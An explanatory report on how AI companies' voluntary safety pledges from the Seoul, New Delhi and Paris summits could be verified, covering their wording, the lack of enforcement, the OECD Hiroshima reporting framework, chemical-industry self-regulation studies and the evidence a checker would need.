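# Verifying AI companies' summit commitments without disclosing sensitive information

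## What have AI companies promised at international summits?

Since 2023, governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence, where heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss what advanced AI can do and how to limit the harm it might cause. AI companies have made public promises at these summits or in connection with them, known as summit commitments or pledges. These commitments are voluntary, and a company faces no legal penalty for breaking one.

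Companies made their three main pledges in Seoul in May 2024, New Delhi in February 2026 and Paris in November 2026. The Seoul and Paris pledges concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of the Seoul pledge concerns safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Verification means that someone other than the company establishes from evidence whether the company kept a commitment. A company's account of its own performance, if no outsider has checked it, is a self-report, however detailed.

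### The summit series

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, notes that the New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes the summits as having grown from ad hoc gatherings into a structured, recurring process.

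The summits' discussion of safety has shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, according to Singh et al. in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from Carnegie India. The agenda changed sharply in Paris, where France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to include innovation and economic opportunity. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Yet they presented them offsite, in hotels around the city, at sessions that the participants had hastily organised, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from the British defence think tank RUSI.

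The Paris Call of November 2026 came out of a separate leaders' meeting, outside the summit series. That meeting shared only its city and host with the 2025 summit.

### Company pledges and government declarations

At each summit, governments have also signed a declaration of their own. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France’s AI Action Summit*, counted 29 signatories at Bletchley Park and 11 in Seoul. The 2025 Paris statement had about 60 signatories, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A year later, the United States, China and the European Union all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Asia Group counts 89 countries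 and international organisations that endorsed it. The digital-governance project CADE, in *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, puts the number above 90 and describes the contents as voluntary principles.

A government's position on a summit declaration does not change what companies have promised. The American refusal in Paris did not release OpenAI or Anthropic from what they had signed in Seoul, and the American endorsement in New Delhi did not commit any American company to anything new. Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call, so identifying the companies' commitments in it requires separating the paragraphs that address developers from those that address policy makers.

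### Seoul: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The list was wider than later ones in that it included a Chinese developer (Zhipu.ai) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), which matters for any international check. The British government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to the update note on its page for the commitments (2024), and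 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the new total as 20.

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. Eight numbered commitments, grouped under three "outcomes", set out what a company's approach should contain.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. It has five commitments under it:

- **I.** Assess a model's risks across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover how well safeguards work as well as what the model can do.
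- **II.** Set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company should explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
- **III.** Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds. Examples are changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for its unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
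- **IV.** Lay down what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. It should continue development and deployment only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.
- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and take account of emerging standards and science.

Commitment IV contains the strongest promise in any of the summit pledges. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. Outsiders advise on the thresholds, which should have "input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". A note at the end of the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, which on paper rules out limits too vague to check.

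The second outcome, accountability, consists of commitment VI alone. Companies promise to adhere to the first five commitments, to build and keep reviewing internal governance for doing so, and to assign people and resources to it. This accountability is internal, and the commitment names no one outside the company to whom it must answer.

The third outcome is transparency towards outsiders, including governments. Under commitment VII, companies agree to tell the public how they are carrying out their other commitments, with an exception for some sensitive information. Under commitment VIII, they agree to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy commitment VIII by stating that no outsider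 checks its adherence.

In the Seoul text, companies do not promise to test their systems with safety institutes, the government bodies that examine AI models. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald nevertheless described Bletchley Park and Seoul as having secured specific commitments from large AI firms to test their systems with a new international network of these institutes. Under the Seoul text, companies "should also consider" the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and home governments are one of several possible sources of those results. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments.

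The commitments also allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they are open about the change and give reasons in public updates. Weakening a framework is therefore not automatically a breach, unless the company does it silently. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this means the threshold rises as the leading models improve, so a signatory whose best model has fallen well behind might argue that it currently has no obligations. The text names nobody to settle such a dispute.

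Besides the eight commitments, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, which closely follows the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. It includes:

- internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm;
- safeguards against theft of model weights, including theft by insiders;
- incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws;
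- ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video;
- public reports on what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it.

A day later in Seoul, technology companies issued a separate document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is easy to mistake for the safety commitments. In it, the companies acknowledge their role in fostering the AI industry and in creating "new added value" while supporting social progress ("The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge*, 2024).

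### New Delhi: usage data and multilingual testing

The Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. There are two.

Under the first commitment, companies analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form. It is titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and is meant to give governments evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second, companies improve how they evaluate their systems across languages, cultures and local uses. A model that performs well in English may do much worse in another language, and an English-only evaluation would miss that.

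These two pledges are about measuring use and performance, so Fortune (2026) overstates their focus on safety when it introduces them as "a pair of safety commitments". Better testing in Hindi or Tamil could well expose safety failures, but the pledges do not revisit the Seoul thresholds or the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The Asia Group names eleven endorsers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, an article in the Indian trade outlet Telecomlive, lists the same companies except Amazon and Cohere. It introduces its list with "includes", so the accounts do not necessarily conflict.

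Unlike most summit promises, the usage pledge has a deadline. Companies are to publish their findings by the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Anyone will then be able to see whether a company has published, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether the figures are right because companies keep the underlying usage records.

The Asia Group adds that companies are expected to report progress on the New Delhi commitments through established channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a questionnaire tied to an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, participation is voluntary, companies write their own answers, and the form takes about three to four hours to complete.

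### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on AI security at the Élysée Palace, which many participants joined by video. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft took part, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The meeting produced a joint declaration, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork and covers several issues they left open.

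In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories jointly commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities are to oversee compliance, and there is also to be "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This is much firmer than anything in the Seoul text. The paragraph addressed to developers is softer. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but with two qualifications: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets an outside group test its models could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to change anything.

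The promise on shutdown is more definite. Developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", which covers training and internal use as well as public release. The Seoul pledge bars a company from developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the risk within its thresholds, while the Paris Call requires it to be able to stop a model that is already running. The Paris Call does not specify when a company must stop a model, and Stanciuc points to the lack of shared risk limits. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. For those copies, developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove the safeguards.

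The declaration's wording on incidents is weaker still. Policy makers, researchers and developers commit in general terms to sharing information, reporting incidents and running early warning systems. On specifics, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that companies and governments classify incidents alike and share timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident and doesn't define a serious one, so it would be hard to show that a company that reported nothing for a year had broken this part of it.

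The promise most relevant to confidentiality is about publication. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. A standard format would help readers compare one company's results with another's. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or assign anyone to decide which findings qualify. Unless the signatories agree on a rule later, each will presumably decide for itself.

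Versions of the declaration differ on whether they mention verification. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification but is otherwise the same at this point. The versions that include the word use it only once, in a statement of shared priorities, and no later paragraph sets up a procedure for it. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

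The lists of signatories differ too. The Canadian list, dated 9 November, has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Sakana AI) and four civil-society and research bodies, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI and the civil-society bodies. It is unclear whether Japan signed. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed. The news agency Jiji Press, in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), reported her call for cooperation but did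 not say whether she had signed. The Canadian government describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so any count of signatories needs a date.

Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are missing from both lists, as are the United States and China, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Only five of the 16 original Seoul signatories are on the Paris lists: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI still have their Seoul promises to keep, but they have made none of the Paris promises on shutdown, incidents or publication. Anyone who grades companies against "the summit commitments" therefore has to use different sets of promises for different companies.

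| Pledge | Date | Company signatories | Content | Stated follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | 16 at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai; later 20 | Risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, no development or deployment if risk stays too high, internal accountability, transparency | Safety framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025; public updates when a company changes its approach |
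| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 19 February 2026 | Anthropic, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI, Soket; Amazon and Cohere on the longer list | Anonymised data on AI use; evaluation across languages and cultures | Usage findings due by the next summit; self-reports through channels such as the Hiroshima framework |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on the Canadian list only | Support for independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing, publication of "non-sensitive findings" | Standard format and public repository for findings, with no date |

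## Why did the pledges come without enforcement?

The three pledges lack four things an enforceable promise would have, and adding one would not supply the others. They have no legal force, and much of their wording is too loose for anyone to show a breach. No body is responsible for monitoring them, and a company that breaks one faces no set consequence.

### The four missing elements

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call has legal force. AGORA lists the Seoul commitments as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted, and the Dutch government published the Paris Call on Government.nl as a "diplomatic statement". A company that breaks either one breaks no law unless a separate law, such as the EU's AI Act, imposes the same duty.

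Even if governments had made the Seoul commitments legally binding, they might still not have known whether companies kept them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding treaty on AI, but Csernatoni (2024) points out in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that the treaty lacks a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcing compliance.

Some summit commitments are worded so vaguely that even someone who could read every file in a company couldn't tell whether it had broken them. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is specific enough to check, as is the New Delhi deadline for usage findings, but much of the Paris Call is not. Its qualifications on independent evaluation would let a company that turned an evaluator away say that the risk did not justify an evaluation. Developers are also "committed to working on a clear governance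 structure" with independent oversight, which a company could do indefinitely without breaking its word. The repeated "as appropriate" in the Seoul text causes the same problem. Better access to confidential records can't solve it, because these passages give no standard to compare the records with.

The Paris Call comes closest to naming a monitor, since it refers to oversight by national authorities. But that oversight has no effect in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but their own government did not. The declaration also mentions an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, but the network's role is to make test methods and results more comparable between countries, not to inspect companies. In Seoul, companies promised only internal accountability, and the New Delhi pledges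 rely on self-reports.

Neither the Seoul text nor the Paris Call sets a penalty for signatories that break it, not even removal from the list of signatories. At Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers had already agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Seoul commitments, made a few weeks later, did not repeat the promise of access. The British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

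### Why nobody filled the gaps

The summits were poorly suited to following up on pledges. The series has no permanent secretariat, so each host government sets its own agenda and then hands over to the next. When the Seoul safety frameworks came due in February 2025, the host was France, which had other priorities. Four months earlier, Csernatoni had written that the French plans played down safety. No official in Paris was responsible for checking which signatories had published their frameworks. India then started over with different pledges, and Switzerland will inherit the deadline for the usage findings.

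A standing monitor would have required governments to agree, and they have struggled to agree on much weaker measures. The United States and the United Kingdom would not sign the non-binding 2025 Paris statement. Governments were still divided in autumn 2026. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted the Paris Call, which cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as part of its groundwork. This is probably the September appeal.

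Csernatoni attributes the lack of enforcement partly to rivalry. States, international organisations and technology companies compete to set global rules that suit them, which has produced overlapping voluntary schemes. Companies can then "pick and choose which guidelines to follow", she writes.

Companies have their own reasons to avoid a strict pledge. Suppose a Seoul signatory has to stop work on a new model because it cannot keep the model's risk below its threshold. It alone loses time and revenue, and if a rival carries on and releases a similar model, the public is hardly any safer. Even a company that would like everyone to stop therefore has a reason not to go first. Enforcement would help only if it covered all the serious competitors, because a company loses less by stopping when its rivals have to stop too. The Paris Call doesn't cover them all, since Google, Meta, Amazon and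 xAI are absent. A company in this position will probably prefer a promise that it can interpret for itself.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 AI risks. The experts placed "competitive dynamics", a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety, among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. Saeri and colleagues also reviewed the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged this risk. The sample did not include several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

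Antitrust rules may have made it hard for the companies to police one another. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox note that these rules often limit the penalties that members of an industry can impose for breaking a collective agreement. An AI industry body that punished a member for releasing a model too early could well face the same limits.

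### The case for voluntary pledges

Voluntary pledges are quicker to agree on than treaties and easier to revise. The Seoul commitments came only six months after the first summit, while a treaty usually takes years. Methods for testing models change fast, so a threshold fixed in a treaty in May 2024 might by now be measuring the wrong thing. Seoul signatories can update their thresholds if they explain why.

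The strongest argument for pledges without enforcement is probably that they could cover companies from more countries. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called the geographical range of the Seoul signatories "a world first". It is hard to imagine all those companies' governments ratifying a common treaty on frontier models in 2024.

Voluntary schemes can also lead to binding ones, as Saeri and colleagues describe in the case of climate reporting. Companies first disclosed their emissions in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected and compared the disclosures. An international task force issued common recommendations in 2017, which later informed mandatory standards. Csernatoni, who is otherwise critical of the summits, also accepts that voluntary commitments have a crucial role in the early regulation of a new technology. But in the climate example,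 the clearest change in behaviour came when reporting was made compulsory. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to Downar et al. (2021), cited by Saeri and colleagues.

CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, which Stanciuc reported, is fair. Amnesty International objected more broadly to the New Delhi summit, arguing that voluntary pledges and industry standards cannot replace enforceable regulation that prevents rights violations and gives victims a remedy, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle". A coalition of digital rights groups said the summit had not meaningfully taken up recommendations from grassroots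 organisations, including calls for independent oversight.

Amnesty's examples were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems. These are largely government uses of AI, and the companies' New Delhi pledges don't cover them. Strict enforcement would therefore have done little for the people Amnesty had in mind.

The arguments from speed, flexibility and reach mostly justify the lack of legal force. They justify the other gaps less well, because a company can also volunteer for an outside check. The Seoul signatories could have named a reviewer, or agreed to publish a yearly list of who had done what, without a treaty. The best counterargument is that fewer companies would have signed stricter terms. The Paris Call gives this some support, since its text is firmer in places and most of the original Seoul signatories did not sign it. But companies may have stayed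 away for other reasons, including the American government's absence.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The nearest thing to a follow-up procedure is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which was developed outside the summits. It is the suggested channel for reporting progress on the New Delhi pledges. The framework is based on a code of conduct with 11 recommended actions, which the G7 group of large democracies adopted in 2023. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, to find a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD designed the framework's questionnaire and opened it in February 2025.

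The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe. The sections covered:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and secures its information;
- what it publishes about its systems;
- its internal governance and handling of incidents;
- how it labels AI-generated content;
- its research on safety;
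- its work to spread the benefits of AI.

None of these is about usage data or performance across languages, although a New Delhi signatory could bring them in under testing or benefits.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has a simpler form, with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents. One aim was to attract small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

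By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports for the year, compared with 25 for 2025. The 2026 reports included ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and apparently Google, as well as from the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Neither year's list includes Meta, xAI or Mistral AI, despite Mistral's pledge in May. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025.

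Of the eleven New Delhi endorsers that The Asia Group named, only four or five have a 2026 report, depending on whether Google is counted. None of the four Indian developers has filed one. Indian companies seem to be eligible, since the technology company Infosys has reported in both years. The missing reports do not break the New Delhi pledge, because the usage findings are not due until June 2027.

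The OECD publishes every report in full, under the company's name. Companies must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and report again at least every twelve months. Under the rules for the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It may ask for supporting information that stays unpublished. This could in principle be the start of a confidential check, but the rules don't provide for one.

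Under the same rules, the OECD displays participants' names and logos on its website and may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its report. This is a stronger consequence than the summit pledges carry. But the secretariat doesn't look for discrepancies, so someone else has to find them first. Companies must also leave confidential and proprietary information out of their reports, which often excludes the evidence needed to settle a doubtful answer.

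Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. They also surveyed people working on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers in the reports "high-level and difficult to verify". The reports were hard to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one took a more model-specific approach and ten mixed the two. Most reports did not clearly separate current practice from plans. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show whether the tests worked.

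Some of the vagueness came from the questions, many of which amounted to asking whether an organisation did a certain thing. Developers of large models were best equipped to answer in detail, yet some were vague about how their policies worked in practice and relied on documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found, which would let readers see which answers had been checked. Companies may resist going further. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

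The framework has some value without verification. Participants told Bogen and colleagues that filling it in helped them clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies. A signed public statement also gives journalists and former employees something specific to contradict. But as a check on summit commitments, the framework only collects self-reports. Saeri and colleagues call it "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

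### What happened when the chemical industry tried this

The American chemical industry provides unusually good data on whether unchecked pledges change what companies do. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and required its members to take part.

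Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, resembled the Seoul commitments in several ways. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The code on pollution, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. A board member of the industry association that ran the program described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

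King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because large plants emit more than small ones, and some branches of the industry are much dirtier than others, they estimated what a plant of a given size and branch would emit each year and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that figure. They then compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

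Companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. King and Lenox had expected this, because poor performers have the most to gain from a respectable label. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in some of their models members improved more slowly by a statistically significant margin.

That last result is less secure. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies and plants. However, this test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care brought no large improvement among its members,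 but it doesn't establish that the programme made them worse.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members started improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members, in which case it led them, rather than the companies that had made the promise, to change their behaviour.

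From 2005, the industry added an outside check by requiring members to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme, before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

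How discouraging this is for outside review of AI pledges depends on what the auditors were checking. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of the 2019 article, explain that a company had to show that it had a management system and was making progress. Certification did not require any particular level of emissions. The equivalent for AI would be an auditor who confirms that a company has a safety framework and a committee to run it, without checking whether a particular model stayed within its thresholds. Certification also had less to add over time, because government rules covered about 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

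The evidence from other certification schemes is more favourable. The same draft describes two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside audits. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones, which suggests that auditing management systems can work.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses the industry's own plants. The institute twice passed its assessment to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the scheme, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It helped that the scheme involved few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the regulator could punish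 a plant that ignored the institute. King later argued more generally, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and have clear and impartial evaluation.

Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power did, but they compete much more fiercely. It also lacks the data that made the chemical studies possible. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report their emissions every year. They thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable public record shows how close each AI model came to its developer's risk thresholds, or what the developer did about it.

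## What would a checker need to see, and which parts are sensitive?

What a checker needs to see depends on the commitment. A checker can verify some summit commitments from a published document alone. Checking others requires an internal record of something the company did once, such as a test, and checking a few requires evidence of how the company behaves every day.

### Three kinds of evidence

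To verify the Seoul promise of a safety framework, a checker needs only the document and its date. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025. Twenty organisations had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so by that count at least eight had missed the February deadline.

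It is harder to check whether a company assessed a model before releasing it. The evidence is in test logs, internal reports and minutes, which outsiders don't normally see. The company may publish a summary, but outsiders may not be able to tell a false self-report from an honest one.

The promise to protect model weights is even harder to check because it covers ongoing conduct, which no single record can prove. A company with good security in March may have given fifty contractors access by June. A checker would need access logs covering a long period, the results of break-in attempts by hired testers, and conversations with staff about what they actually do. The absence of a known theft proves little, since the company may not have noticed one. An outside certificate helps somewhat. Anthropic has one for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but it mainly covers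 the management system, as the chemical industry's certificates do.

Homewood and colleagues divide a reviewer's sources more finely, into four groups. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and public policies, describe how a company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, describe how it puts those policies into practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews, help show whether people follow the procedures, and technical sources come from the models and computer systems. The most minimal review they propose uses only structural sources, so it could confirm that a company has a testing policy but not that anyone ran the tests.

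Some commitments, such as the New Delhi usage pledge, need more than one kind of evidence. For the Paris promise on shutdown, a checker might start with the written procedure and the record of a drill, then check again later because the mechanism may not work on newer systems.

When the evidence is internal, a lack of public proof doesn't establish a breach. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies were protecting their model weights, as they had promised. Eleven scored zero, which meant only that the researchers had found no adequate document from those companies. The researchers note that a company may keep this promise without publishing anything about it.

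### Breaking down one commitment

Seoul commitment I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. A checker can't tell whether a company did this for a particular model, because the commitment doesn't define what counts as an assessment or when deployment begins. The checker can verify it by splitting it into smaller claims and finding a record for each.

| Claim | Record that would settle it | Who normally has the record |
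|---|---|---|
| The model was a frontier model when it came out | Benchmark results for it and its leading rivals on that date | Mostly public |
| Outsiders could first use it on a certain date | Release announcement; server log of first outside use | Public; the log is internal |
| The company tested this version, or one close enough to stand in for it | Test logs with version numbers and start and end times | The company |
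| The tests covered the severe risks in the company's safety framework | Test plan, compared with the framework | The company; the framework is public |
| The assessment took account of safeguards and likely uses | Risk report; test results with safeguards on and off | The company, sometimes with a public summary |
| The company considered outside test results, or had a reason not to | Agreements with testers, their dated reports, a note of the reason | The company and the testers |
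| Whoever approved the release had the assessment first | Dated minutes or a signed approval | The company |

The first claim can determine whether a company publishes a safety report at all. In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That may well be right under the Seoul definition, but a checker would have to decide whether it is before going any further.

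The third claim involves the most judgement. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the version they tested may differ from the version the public gets. A checker would need to know what changed after testing and whether the changes could have affected the model's dangerous abilities.

Checking the last claim mostly means comparing dates. If the approval came on a Monday and the risk report that Thursday, the company didn't use the report to decide, however thorough it was. Records made at the time are much better evidence than an account written after a complaint. A checker could also compare them with records the company doesn't control, such as an outside tester's emails.

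Even if all seven claims are true, the assessment may have been poor. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether a company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk). The table mostly covers compliance.

### What companies may want to withhold

Security details are the clearest case for secrecy. A reviewer might learn which hardware and software suppliers a company uses and how its defences work, and an attacker could use this information to find a weak point. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The theft of model weights would deprive the company of a very expensive asset and put the public at risk, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards.

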